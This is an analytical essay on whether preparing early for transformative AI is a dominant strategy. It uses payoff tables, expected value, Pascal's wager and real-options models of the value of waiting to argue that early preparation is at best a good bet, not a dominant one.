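# Is Preparing Early for a Transformative Technology a Dominant Strategy?

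## The claim and the terms it uses

A transformative technology is one that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows whether or when such a technology will arrive, so governments, firms and households must choose whether to prepare early, by spending on readiness before they know, or late, by waiting for a warning and preparing only if it comes. Some people who expect a great deal from artificial intelligence (AI) say that preparing early is a *dominant strategy*. In game theory, this means an option that never does worse than any alternative, whatever happens.

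Alex Brogan makes the claim outright in *V. The Prep Window*, a chapter in an online series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Brogan writes that from a game-theoretic view "early AGI prep is the dominant strategy", and takes the reasoning from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a believer in God loses little if wrong and gains everything if right. In the AGI version, preparing early requires little sacrifice and being unprepared could be catastrophic. Nobody can prove whether AGI will arrive within five years, and Brogan treats that uncertainty as a reason to act. Brogan's main precedent is COVID-19. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic, and a few months later the people who had taken the possibility seriously had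 already stocked up or moved.

Others defend the weaker claim that some preparation is worthwhile under uncertainty, which does not require early preparation to be a dominant strategy. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that AI systems improving AI systems will set off a runaway "intelligence explosion", but finds one credible enough to justify preparing now, with a mix of work that would make sense whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* accepts that very powerful AI may never come and recommends having a plan anyway, because making one takes few resources.

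### Acts, states and payoffs

Judging Brogan's version requires a few terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result is uncertain. An *act* is something the decision-maker can choose to do, such as taking an umbrella to work. A *state* of the world is a way things may turn out that the decision-maker does not control, such as rain in the afternoon. A *payoff* is how good the result is for the decision-maker, given the act and the state. If it rains, for example, the payoff of taking the umbrella reflects both staying dry and having to carry it. A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and a payoff in each cell, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*.

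Comparing acts state by state in the table is reliable only if the acts don't change how likely each state is. A bicycle lock changes the chance of theft, so a cyclist can't justify skipping it by arguing that this saves ten seconds whether or not a thief takes the bicycle. "The technology arrives" is a fair state for a household buying supplies, because the household has no influence on whether the technology arrives, but it is a doubtful one for a government that prepares by slowing the technology down.

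Let *u(a, s)* be the payoff of act *a* in state *s*. Act *a* **strictly dominates** act *b* if *u(a, s)* > *u(b, s)* in every state. For a traveller who cares only about time, a train that is faster than the bus both on clear roads and in heavy traffic strictly dominates the bus. Act *a* **weakly dominates** *b* if *u(a, s)* ≥ *u(b, s)* in every state, with a strict inequality in at least one. A refundable ticket weakly dominates a non-refundable ticket at the same price because the two are equally good if the trip goes ahead and the refundable one is better if it doesn't.

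Giacomo Bonanno (2015) also insists on the difference between "dominates" and "dominant" in *Game Theory*, an open-access textbook. An act dominates some other act, which the speaker should name. A dominant act does at least as well as every other act on the list. So if early preparation is *the* dominant strategy, it has to do at least as well as not preparing, preparing late, and preparing less.

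**Expected value** is the average of an act's payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = $0.50, compared with zero for not playing. Playing is the better bet, but it does not dominate not playing, because it leaves the player worse off if the coin lands tails.

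To show that an option is dominant, you only need to know the order of the payoffs within each column, not their sizes or any probabilities. Calculating expected value requires both sizes and probabilities, so an argument that relies on them is an expected-value argument. For example, Brogan says that even a 1% chance of climate change being real would demand a response because the possible disaster is so large. This is an expected-value argument because it depends on the 1% and the size of the disaster. In the next chapter of the series, *VI. Thriving Through Transition*, Brogan also makes the case for AGI preparation in these terms, writing that the mathematics of expected value overwhelmingly favours action.

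### Nature and other players

"Dominant" can refer to a comparison of strategies across states of nature, such as rain or an earthquake, or across other people's choices. The second is the usual sense in game theory, where each player's payoff depends on what everybody does.

Bonanno gives the example of a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal $100,000. If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. For a contestant who cares only about her own winnings, stealing is weakly dominant because it doubles her money if the other splits and makes no difference if the other steals. But Bonanno points out that splitting can be strictly dominant for a contestant who values fairness and wishes the other well. Dominance therefore depends on whose payoffs are used and what that person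 cares about. An AI company and the public might assign quite different payoffs to the outcomes of preparing early or not.

Brogan's essay shifts between the two comparisons. It appeals to game theory and opens with Sun Tzu's advice to rely on one's own readiness and not on the enemy staying away, where the enemy is another player. The argument that follows uses Brogan's image of AGI as a storm, which is a state of nature because whether it comes doesn't depend on whether anyone has built shelters. Elsewhere, Brogan blames past failures to prepare partly on a tragedy of the commons, a game between players in which everyone assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem.

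Each comparison needs its own proof. Suppose a household is deciding whether to add sandbags to a levee it shares with its neighbours. If the neighbours have already piled up enough, the extra bags change nothing. If they have done almost nothing, the levee fails anyway. In both cases the household gains nothing from its work, even though the flood came. Comparing only "flood" and "no flood" misses this.

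### The simplest table

In a model without other players, the decision-maker chooses between two acts, and the world is in one of two states. *C* is the cost of preparing, and *L* is the loss that preparing averts. Costs and losses carry a minus sign, so higher numbers are better.

| | Technology arrives | Technology does not arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | −*C* | −*C* |
| Do not prepare | −*L* | 0 |

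Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting by machine learning, uses it to estimate the value of a forecast to people with different amounts at stake, and credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). In the decision rule, let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives.

- Expected value of preparing: *p*(−*C*) + (1 − *p*)(−*C*) = −*C*
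- Expected value of not preparing: *p*(−*L*) + (1 − *p*)(0) = −*pL*
- Preparing is the better bet when −*C* > −*pL*, that is, when ***p* > *C*/*L***

The ratio *C*/*L* is the threshold probability. If a city can spend $2 million to avert a loss of $100 million, its threshold is 2%. At a 5% probability of arrival, going unprepared costs $5 million on average, so the city should spend the money. At 1%, it costs $1 million on average, so the city should not. The decision depends on the cost as well as the forecast. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, applies the same rule to deciding whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. With a 30% probability of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

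If the technology arrives, preparing is better, provided that *C* is less than *L*. If it does not arrive, preparing is worse for any *C* above zero, because the prepared party has spent *C* and the unprepared party has spent nothing. Neither act therefore dominates the other, strictly or weakly. Brogan writes that preparing early "costs little", which concedes that *C* is above zero, and that is enough to make the claim false.

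Raising the stakes does not make preparation dominant. *L* appears in only one cell, under "arrives". Making it a thousand times bigger divides the threshold probability by a thousand, which may well make preparation an excellent bet, but it leaves the other column unchanged. Only a change in that column could produce dominance. If preparing were free, it would weakly dominate doing nothing. If it brought side benefits worth more than its cost even without the technology, it would strictly dominate. Toby Stuart's article for *Time*, *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make* (2025), argues partly along these lines that better education and more flexible labour markets would be worth having even if AI changed little. Measures of this kind are called no-regret measures, and whether a measure qualifies has to be judged case by case.

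The table's simplifications also favour preparation. It assumes that preparing works. If a $2 million programme has only an even chance of averting the $100 million loss, it averts $50 million on average and the threshold doubles to 4%. The table also has no row for late preparation. Someone who could count on a timely warning would pay *C* only if the technology were coming. Early preparation is better than waiting for that warning only if waiting causes problems, most obviously when the lead time (how long the preparation takes to work) exceeds the warning time (how long before arrival the warning comes), or when late preparation costs much more.

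### What counts as preparation

A single *C* stands for very different outlays. Some of Brogan's advice in *VI. Thriving Through Transition* takes little money or effort, such as using a password manager and an authenticator app, and checking odd requests through a second channel. Brogan also suggests keeping 6 to 12 months of living costs in cash or short-term government debt, having somewhere to retreat outside the big cities with several months of supplies, and securing a second passport or a long-term visa. Brogan further advises against multi-year credentials unless they pay off within 18 months. In a world without AGI, someone who skipped medical training because of this advice would have given up a career as a doctor.

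The range is just as wide for societies. Research on making AI safe mostly takes researchers' time, which they could have spent on other work. Teaching new skills costs money that schools might have spent anyway. The cost of changing institutions is harder to estimate. Stuart's list includes benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, trading halts for AI-driven markets, rules for how courts treat contracts signed by AI agents, and pilots of a universal basic income that he admits might prove unnecessary. He judges that the losses would be "hardly catastrophic" if the transformation never came, which seems right for pilots but is less obvious for a permanent change in how a country distributes income.

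Slowing deployment is among the preparations that sacrifice the most. Ord's proposals, in Wiblin's summary, include a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which would forgo whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives that loss great weight in a working paper on when to develop superintelligence (Bostrom 2026). He compares development to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and adds that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If he is right, a badly designed slowdown can be the worse choice even if the technology arrives. An argument that bases *C* on the cost of a password manager cannot justify a moratorium, which needs its own estimate of *C* and its own threshold.

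### Kinds of evidence

Once the table is filled in, logic alone determines whether any act in it dominates. Filling it in is the hard part, and no one kind of evidence covers all of it. Models of a single decision-maker who can wait quantify the value of keeping the decision open and show how that value changes when people learn simply by waiting, or when spending or harm is irreversible. Models of slowing a technology take into account that some knowledge comes only from using it. Models with several decision-makers can show whether one party's best act depends on what the others do, which the two-by-two table leaves out.

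Numerical estimates for AI assign values to *p*, *C* and *L*. They can be used to judge whether preparing is the better bet and roughly how much to spend, but they are only as good as the guesses that go into them. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they can wait or when they share a danger with others, but not how they ought to behave. Past preparations, such as those for the year 2000 bug, provide real costs and results, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The record in AI since 2014 bears most directly on Brogan's claim, because it can be used to check which early work kept its value as the technology changed and what people learned by waiting.

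## What the payoff table proves and what it does not

People who doubt the case for early preparation usually propose preparing late rather than ignoring the technology for good, so the table needs a third row. The figures here are invented and show a government's losses in billions of dollars, so lower numbers are better.

| | Technology arrives | Technology does not arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
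| Prepare early | 21 | 1 |
| Prepare late | 63 | 0 |
| Never prepare | 100 | 0 |

Early preparation costs 1 whatever happens and still leaves damage of 20 if the technology arrives. Late preparation costs 3, because the government has to hurry, and leaves damage of 60 because some of the work comes too late to help. A government that waits for a warning and never gets one pays nothing.

Late preparation weakly dominates never preparing, because it loses 63 instead of 100 if the technology arrives and the two are equal if it doesn't. Early preparation still dominates neither, because it loses 1 if the technology doesn't arrive, which is more than either of the others loses. So dominance rules out never preparing, but it can't settle the choice between early and late.

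The government can choose by comparing expected losses. If *p* is the probability that the technology arrives, preparing early loses 1 + 20*p* on average and preparing late loses 63*p*. Preparing early therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 1/43, or about 2.3%. At a 5% probability, preparing early loses 2 on average and preparing late loses 3.15. At 1%, the losses are 1.2 and 0.63, so the government should wait.

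The same steps give a general rule. Suppose early preparation costs *C*₁ and leaves a loss of *R*₁ if the technology arrives, while late preparation costs *C*₂ and leaves a loss of *R*₂.

- Expected loss from preparing early: *C*₁ + *pR*₁
- Expected loss from preparing late: *p*(*C*₂ + *R*₂)
- Early preparation is the better bet when ***p* > *C*₁/(*C*₂ + *R*₂ − *R*₁)**

The loss of 100 from never preparing does not appear in this formula. Someone who compares early preparation only with doing nothing gets a threshold of 1/80, or 1.25%, which is too low. Between 1.25% and 2.3%, preparing early is better than doing nothing but worse than waiting.

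The threshold depends on *R*₂ − *R*₁, the harm that early preparation would prevent and late preparation would not. If late preparation worked as well as early preparation, the threshold would rise to 1/3, whether both left damage of 20 or 20,000. The size of the catastrophe wouldn't matter, because starting early would only save the government the extra cost of hurrying. If the gap between the two were 400 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1/403. An advocate who points to the scale of the disaster therefore still has to show how much more of it an early start would prevent. Brogan does give a reason to expect a large gap, since AGI might compress decades of progress into months once it passes certain thresholds. This claim about warning time supports the case for early preparation better than the comparison with Pascal does.

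The late row also assumes a perfect warning. If a usable warning came only half the time, waiting would lose an average of 81.5 when the technology arrived, and the threshold would fall to about 1.6%. False alarms would also make waiting worse, since the government would sometimes spend 3 unnecessarily. Early preparation would still not dominate as long as there was some chance of neither an arrival nor a false alarm. Better information also has value, which models of a decision-maker who can wait are designed to measure.

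### Pascal's separate wagers

Pascal faced the same problem. In 1972, the philosopher Ian Hacking showed that the passage known as "Pascal's wager" contains several distinct arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* counts three, as Hacking did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a fourth at the end of the passage.

Pascal begins with an argument that uses no probabilities. If God exists, the believer gains everything and the unbeliever ends in misery. If God doesn't exist, both stay as they are. Believing *superdominates* not believing, meaning that its worst result is at least as good as the best result of the alternative, and it is better in at least one state. But this holds only because the argument assumes that a believer loses nothing if God doesn't exist. Pascal imagines a reader who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." A believer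 who gives up worldly pleasures for a God who doesn't exist has lost something, just as the government that prepares needlessly has lost 1.

Pascal turns to expected value instead of defending the first table against this reader. He argues that if the chances were even, it would be worth staking one life to win three. He then drops the assumption of even chances, because an infinite reward makes the bet worth taking at any positive probability that isn't infinitely small. Philosophers normally mean this last argument when they refer to the wager, and its conclusion is that belief is the better bet. An appeal to Pascal can likewise support the conclusion that preparing early for AGI is the better bet, but it can't show that early preparation is a dominant strategy.

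In the fourth argument, Pascal claims that the believer will "gain in this life" by becoming honest, grateful and a good friend. If so, the believer is better off even if God doesn't exist, and the probability that God exists again stops mattering. Whether Pascal's claim is true depends on the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the atheist might be a happy hedonist and the believer a miserable puritan.

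### Measures worth taking anyway

The case for no-regret measures has the same structure as Pascal's fourth argument. Suppose early preparation brings side benefits worth *B* whether or not the technology arrives. Its losses become 21 − *B* and 1 − *B*, so it dominates late preparation once *B* is at least 1, the cost of preparing early. A smaller benefit still lowers the threshold. If *B* is 0.8, the net cost is 0.2 and the threshold falls from 1/43 to 1/215, or about 0.5%.

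This is a sound way to restore dominance, but it justifies less than it seems to. A government that plans to wait has just as much reason to take a measure whose present benefits justify it. If better defences against ordinary hacking are worth buying today, they belong in all three rows of the table, so they cancel out when the rows are compared and give no reason to start early on anything else.

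Judging measures as a bundle leads to a related mistake. Suppose the hacking defences cost 1 and save 3 in ordinary crime, while a stockpile of specialised equipment costs 1 and is useless without the technology. A government that buys both comes out ahead by 1 even if the technology never arrives, so the bundle strictly dominates doing nothing. But buying only the defences would have put it ahead by 2, so the bundle does not dominate that option, and the stockpile has to pass its own threshold.

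The side benefits also have to exceed what the money would have achieved elsewhere. A retraining programme that does some good is not a no-regret measure if the same teachers and classrooms would have done more good in ordinary schools.

### Preparing for the wrong scenario

So far the table has treated arrival as a single event, though it could take different forms. The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that "God exists" also covers more than one possibility. Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same reasoning. If Allah exists and punishes those who worship the Christian God, wagering on the Christian God may be the worst thing a person could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "Professor's God" who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest, including anyone who takes Pascal's wager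 for that reason.

A technology can also arrive in a form that makes earlier preparations useless or harmful. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives examples from the history of regulation. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, its cost threshold would have excluded a model of just the kind it was meant to cover.

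The table can account for this with one more column. Suppose that if the technology arrives in an unexpected form, the early preparations get in the way and the government loses 90, while a government that waited loses 63. Let *p* be the probability of the expected form and *q* the probability of the unexpected one. Preparing early is better when 43*p* > 1 + 26*q*. If both are 10%, preparing early is still better, since 4.3 is greater than 3.6, but if *q* rises to 15% while *p* stays at 10%, waiting is better.

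Pascal's defenders have argued similarly. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when several gods offer an infinite reward, one should bet on the most probable. Others would leave out gods that seem bizarre or have no tradition behind them. Critics answer that when the stakes are infinite, a possibility can't be ignored just because it is unlikely. The dispute is easier to resolve for finite losses, because an unlikely column in the payoff table gets a small weight.

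Another defence is that the wager supports believing in some god, even if it can't be used to choose between religions. The equivalent for a technology is to build general readiness that would be useful in many scenarios, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

### Radical optionality

Under "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock propose that AI companies report on their most advanced models and that the law protect employees who reveal dangers. They also propose that governments test models, help secure them against theft, and hire far more technical experts.

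The table reflects the argument's four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so *p* is not negligible. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, which favours general readiness over detailed rules. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, so never preparing is not a serious option. The fourth is that building the capacity to govern it takes years. This assumption matters most for the timing, because it makes late preparation leave more damage than early preparation. A government that could hire and train its experts in a month would have much less reason to start now.

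Winter and Bullock say these policies would increase safety "without imposing significant costs on innovation." This is plausible for some of them. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But they admit that audits would be more of a burden, that badly drafted reporting rules could become onerous, and that broad whistleblower protection might help employees steal trade secrets.

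Even if the programme puts only a small burden on companies, taxpayers would have to pay for it, and Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. A legislature that uses political capital on AI has less for health care or defence. Winter and Bullock also accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative systems were clearly not on the way. In that column of the payoff table, the government has paid for something it has little use for, so radical optionality doesn't dominate waiting, and they don't claim that it does. Given their assumptions, it is a good bet, and the cheapest measures on the list may come close to being no-regret.

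Winter and Bullock first consider the objection that officials who have the staff and legal powers to intervene may do so too early or for bad reasons. They answer that elected bodies should supervise the regulators, and that the powers to gather information and hire experts are not easily abused. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list because they worry about abuse. Their answer works better for hiring than for flexible rules that an agency can rewrite by itself, so the downside of readiness depends partly on who ends up using it.

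They justify spending so much by its expected value. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they write, a 5% chance of some good effect on so important a transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. That doesn't follow unless the effect is large enough. At 5%, success must be worth 20 times a measure's cost to break even, and 20,000 times its cost to return a thousandfold. For a $1 billion programme, a thousandfold return means $20 trillion of benefit beyond what late preparation would have achieved. A programme might be worth that much, but the argument needs an estimate of the benefit to show it.

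### Losses without limit

One way to avoid the estimate is to treat human extinction as infinitely bad, so that any positive probability of it seems to outweigh any finite cost. Winter and Bullock do not rely on this argument, because AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and they see no reason to think its risks are more infinite than its benefits.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also prevents the calculation from ranking the two acts. Suppose that if the technology arrives, the chance of extinction is 20% after early preparation and 60% after late preparation. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so both acts have an infinite expected loss. Philosophers have made the same objection to Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God also has an infinite expected reward,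 and so does going for a hamburger if you might end up believing anyway.

A natural reply is that a 90% chance of an infinite reward is better than a 10% chance, even though both have infinite expected value. Hájek and Jackson discuss this reply in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, along with several ways to rebuild expected utility theory around it. Standard versions of the theory exclude infinite values by assuming that if someone prefers a great prize to $1, and $1 to nothing, then some small chance of the prize is worth exactly $1 to them. This assumption fails for an infinite prize, because any chance above zero is worth more than $1 and a zero chance is worth nothing.

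A very large finite loss avoids these difficulties and can still outweigh everything else in the calculation. But it leads to a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The expected return is 100 days, so he hands over the wallet. Anyone who follows expected value strictly seems open to exploitation by whoever makes the biggest promise.

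Hájek and Jackson report that treating such tiny probabilities as zero causes other problems. One philosopher has argued that people who ignore small probabilities will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Others have argued that people can stop tiny chances of vast stakes from determining their choices only if they are extremely risk-averse or have circular preferences. A different answer is that for every mugger who rewards people for paying, one can imagine another who rewards them for refusing. Hájek and Jackson consider the question open.

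Most of the debate about preparing for AI doesn't depend on whether astronomical stakes can justify acting on a tiny probability. Someone who puts the probability of arrival at 10% is well above a threshold of 1/43 and doesn't need astronomical stakes to justify preparing. Only someone who thinks arrival is almost impossible needs them, and the same reasoning would then justify preparing for any disaster that anyone can describe. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a similar objection in 1978 to a proposal to ban recombinant DNA research if it had any chance of creating an unstoppable germ.

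### When preparing changes the odds

An act can be better in every column of a payoff table and still be the wrong choice. For example, leaving a bicycle unlocked saves ten seconds whether or not someone tries to steal it, but it makes theft more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who helped develop modern decision theory, made this point with nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes and discusses the passage. A pacifist might argue that without nuclear weapons war is less terrible and peace is cheaper, so disarming is better whatever happens. With invented losses, the table might look like this:

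| | War | Peace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | 100 | 10 |
| Disarm | 90 | 0 |

Disarming strictly dominates. But supporters of nuclear weapons say the weapons deter war. If the chance of war is 10% when the country arms and 50% when it disarms, arming loses 19 on average and disarming loses 45. Jeffrey concluded that dominance settles the matter only if the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever act the country chooses. The pacifist could argue that they are the same because the weapons cause as many wars by accident as they prevent by deterrence, but that would be an argument about probabilities, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

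The same difficulty applies to no-regret measures. If early preparation has side benefits of 2, it loses 19 if the technology arrives and −1 (a gain of 1) if it does not, so it strictly dominates late preparation, which loses 63 or nothing. But if the preparation trains engineers who go on to build the technology, and this raises the probability of arrival from 1% to 10%, preparing early loses 1 on average and waiting loses only 0.63. Preparation could also raise the probability by alarming a rival into speeding up. A slowdown may instead make arrival less likely, which favours preparing, but the argument still has to use probabilities.

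Pascal's stronger relation, superdominance, would avoid this problem. One act superdominates another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best, so no change in the odds can reverse the ranking. Preparing for a catastrophe rarely meets that standard, because a prepared society that suffers the catastrophe is usually worse off than an unprepared one that never faces it.

Jeffrey's remedy was to calculate the expected value of each act using the probabilities that hold if one chooses it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, also recommend looking for states that the choice can't affect. For anyone who enjoys smoking, it seems to dominate when the columns are "you get cancer" and "you don't", but not when they are "smoking causes cancer" and "it doesn't", because smoking is worse if it does cause cancer. The table for early preparation is missing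 the column "the technology arrives only if we prepare", in which the early row loses 19 and the late row loses nothing.

A correlation alone between preparing and arrival should not count. Cities that store more emergency supplies probably have more earthquakes, because they lie near faults, but a city can't make an earthquake less likely by storing less. The philosopher Robert Nozick insisted on this distinction between correlation and influence, and Schmidtz and Wright add that it is reasonable for people to allow for their choice having an influence when they can't rule it out.

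### Choosing without probabilities

Nobody knows the probability of arrival, so some people would like a decision rule that doesn't use it. Two well-known rules use no probabilities, and both favour early preparation in the original table.

*Maximin* means choosing the act whose worst result is the least bad. The worst results are losses of 21 for early preparation, 63 for late and 100 for never, so early preparation is the maximin choice. An act's *regret* in a column is how much worse it does than the best act in that column, and *minimax regret* means choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest.

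| Regret | Technology arrives | Technology does not arrive | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare early | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare late | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Never prepare | 79 | 0 | 79 |

Early preparation again wins by a wide margin, since the most a government can regret is having wasted 1. This may be what people mean when they call it dominant. But under a rule that ignores probabilities, early preparation would still win if the chance of arrival were one in a million, and at those odds it is a waste of money.

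The two rules also differ in how much a government following them would spend. If the cost of early preparation rises and the rest of the table stays the same, a government that follows maximin will prepare early until the cost reaches 43, and one that follows minimax regret will stop at 21.5. Under expected value the limit is 43*p*, where *p* is the probability of arrival. So when early and late preparation are the only options, maximin amounts to acting as if arrival were certain, and minimax regret to acting as if its probability were one half. Few people who say they have no idea of the probability would accept either number if asked directly.

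The choice a rule gives can also change when a state is added to the list. Suppose the table includes the column in which the technology takes an unexpected form, with losses of 90 for early preparation, 63 for late and 100 for never. The worst loss from early preparation is then 90, so late preparation becomes the maximin choice. Early preparation remains the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is only 27. The added column reverses the maximin choice however improbable that state is, and someone who refuses to use probabilities has no obvious grounds for leaving it out.

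## Models of one decision-maker who can wait

A government that doesn't prepare for a technology this year can still prepare next year, when it may know more. The payoff table represents this possibility with a single row for late preparation. Economists have studied it in more detail, mostly for firms deciding when to make an investment they can't reverse, and their models estimate the value of keeping the decision open.

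### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it can't get back once the factory is built. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 now.

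The expected price is $100 in every year, so building now is worth

−800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = **$300**.

The rule that business schools usually teach is to invest when the expected income, in today's money, at least covers the cost. By that rule the firm should build. But suppose it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. That plan is worth

½ × (−800/1.1 + 150/1.1 + 150/1.1² + …) = ½ × (−727 + 1,500) ≈ **$386**.

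The $86 difference is the option value of waiting. It exists because the firm can delay and cannot recover the $800. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now.

Splitting the two plans by what happens to the price shows where the $86 comes from.

| Value today | Price rises | Price falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | $800 | −$200 |
| Wait a year | $773 | $0 |

Neither building now nor waiting dominates the other. Waiting costs the firm $27 if the price rises, because the firm misses a year of sales, but saves it $200 if the price falls, because the firm never builds. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

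The firm should build now rather than wait if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales would then outweigh the losses avoided by waiting. At a cost of $800, it should build now if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

The same reasoning can favour early preparation. In the factory example, delay costs the firm little if it turns out to want the factory and saves it a lot if it doesn't. But in the three-act table, waiting costs the government an extra $42 billion if the technology arrives and saves it only $1 billion if it doesn't.

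### How far benefits must exceed costs

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out what to do when new information keeps arriving. Their opening example is a government that could build a canal through Everglades National Park. Because the government can delay the canal but can't restore the ecology after building it, it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

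To calculate the margin, they let the value of the completed project, *V*, drift and fluctuate at random from moment to moment, while the cost *I* stays fixed. In Pindyck's version of the solution, the firm should invest once *V* reaches

***V\* = β/(β − 1) × I***, where *β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √([(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²).

Here *r* is the interest rate, and *σ* measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. *δ* is the yearly return the firm gives up by not owning the project yet, like the rent an investor misses by holding an option on a building instead of owning it. When *δ* is above zero, *β* is greater than 1, so the trigger is above the cost.

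If *r* and *δ* are both 4% and *σ* is 20%, *β* is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Raising *σ* to 30% raises this trigger to about 2.8 times the cost, because there is more to learn. Raising *δ* to 8% instead lowers the trigger to about 1.4 times the cost, because delay is more expensive. If delay cost nothing, the firm would never invest, and if it were extremely expensive, the business-school rule would be right.

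Writers on the subject often repeat McDonald and Siegel's finding that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are double its cost. In their model, the required ratio is exactly two when the project's value has no expected growth and the variance of its yearly changes equals the interest rate. If both are 2%, the value typically swings by about 14% a year, which is modest. But the ratio is sensitive to the other inputs. With the variance still at 2%, it falls to 1.56 if the interest rate is 5%. If the interest rate stays at 2% but the project's value is expected to shrink, the ratio is 1.20 for a decline of 5% a year and 1.04 for a decline of 25%.

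McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that might vanish suddenly, as an inventor's would if a rival brought out a better product. They show that a firm facing this risk should add its yearly probability to the interest rate. This extension fits preparation especially well, because a government that is still waiting when the technology arrives has lost its chance to be ready. With a 10% chance of arrival each year, and 2% for both the interest rate and the variance, the trigger falls from 2 to 1.33.

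The government in the three-act table would still prepare early with a trigger of 2, because at a 10% probability of arrival, early preparation costs $1 billion and averts $8 billion of expected loss compared with never preparing. The option value of waiting matters most for preparations whose expected benefits only just exceed their cost.

### What a forecast is worth

The government can also buy information instead of waiting for it. In the three-act table, with a 10% probability of arrival, early preparation loses $21 billion if the technology arrives and $1 billion if it doesn't, an average of $3 billion. A government with a perfect forecast today would prepare early if the technology was coming and do nothing otherwise, losing an average of $21 billion × 0.1 = $2.1 billion. The forecast is worth the difference, $0.9 billion. This is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most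 anyone should pay to remove the uncertainty before choosing. Here it equals the expected cost of wasted preparation, a 90% chance of wasting $1 billion.

A government that waits eventually gets the same information for free, but too late to use it well. It loses $63 billion if the technology arrives, or $6.3 billion on average. That average is $3.3 billion more than it would lose by preparing early without a forecast.

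Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the probability of arrival were 1%, the government would do better to wait if it had no forecast, and perfect foresight would be worth $0.42 billion. The value of foresight peaks at about $0.98 billion at the threshold probability of 2.3%. It falls to $0.5 billion at a probability of 50%, because the government would prepare anyway and would probably be right to.

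Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a mediocre one can be worth nothing. Suppose a panel of experts is right 80% of the time, whether or not the technology is coming. If the panel predicts no arrival, the probability falls from 10% to 2.7%. That is still above the threshold, so the government should prepare early whatever the panel reports and has no reason to pay for the report. If the panel were right 90% of the time, a prediction of no arrival would lower the probability to 1.2%. The government would then wait, and the advice would be worth $0.39 billion. So studying the question before preparing makes sense only if some possible result would change the plan and the study would finish in time.

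### Sunk costs and lasting harm

In Pindyck's example, the only thing the firm can't undo is its own spending. Environmental economists started from the other kind of irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, considered choices such as whether to develop wilderness. Developers can build on it later, but nobody can turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. The chance of learning more about what the land is worth gives even a society that is indifferent to risk an extra reason to leave it alone for now.

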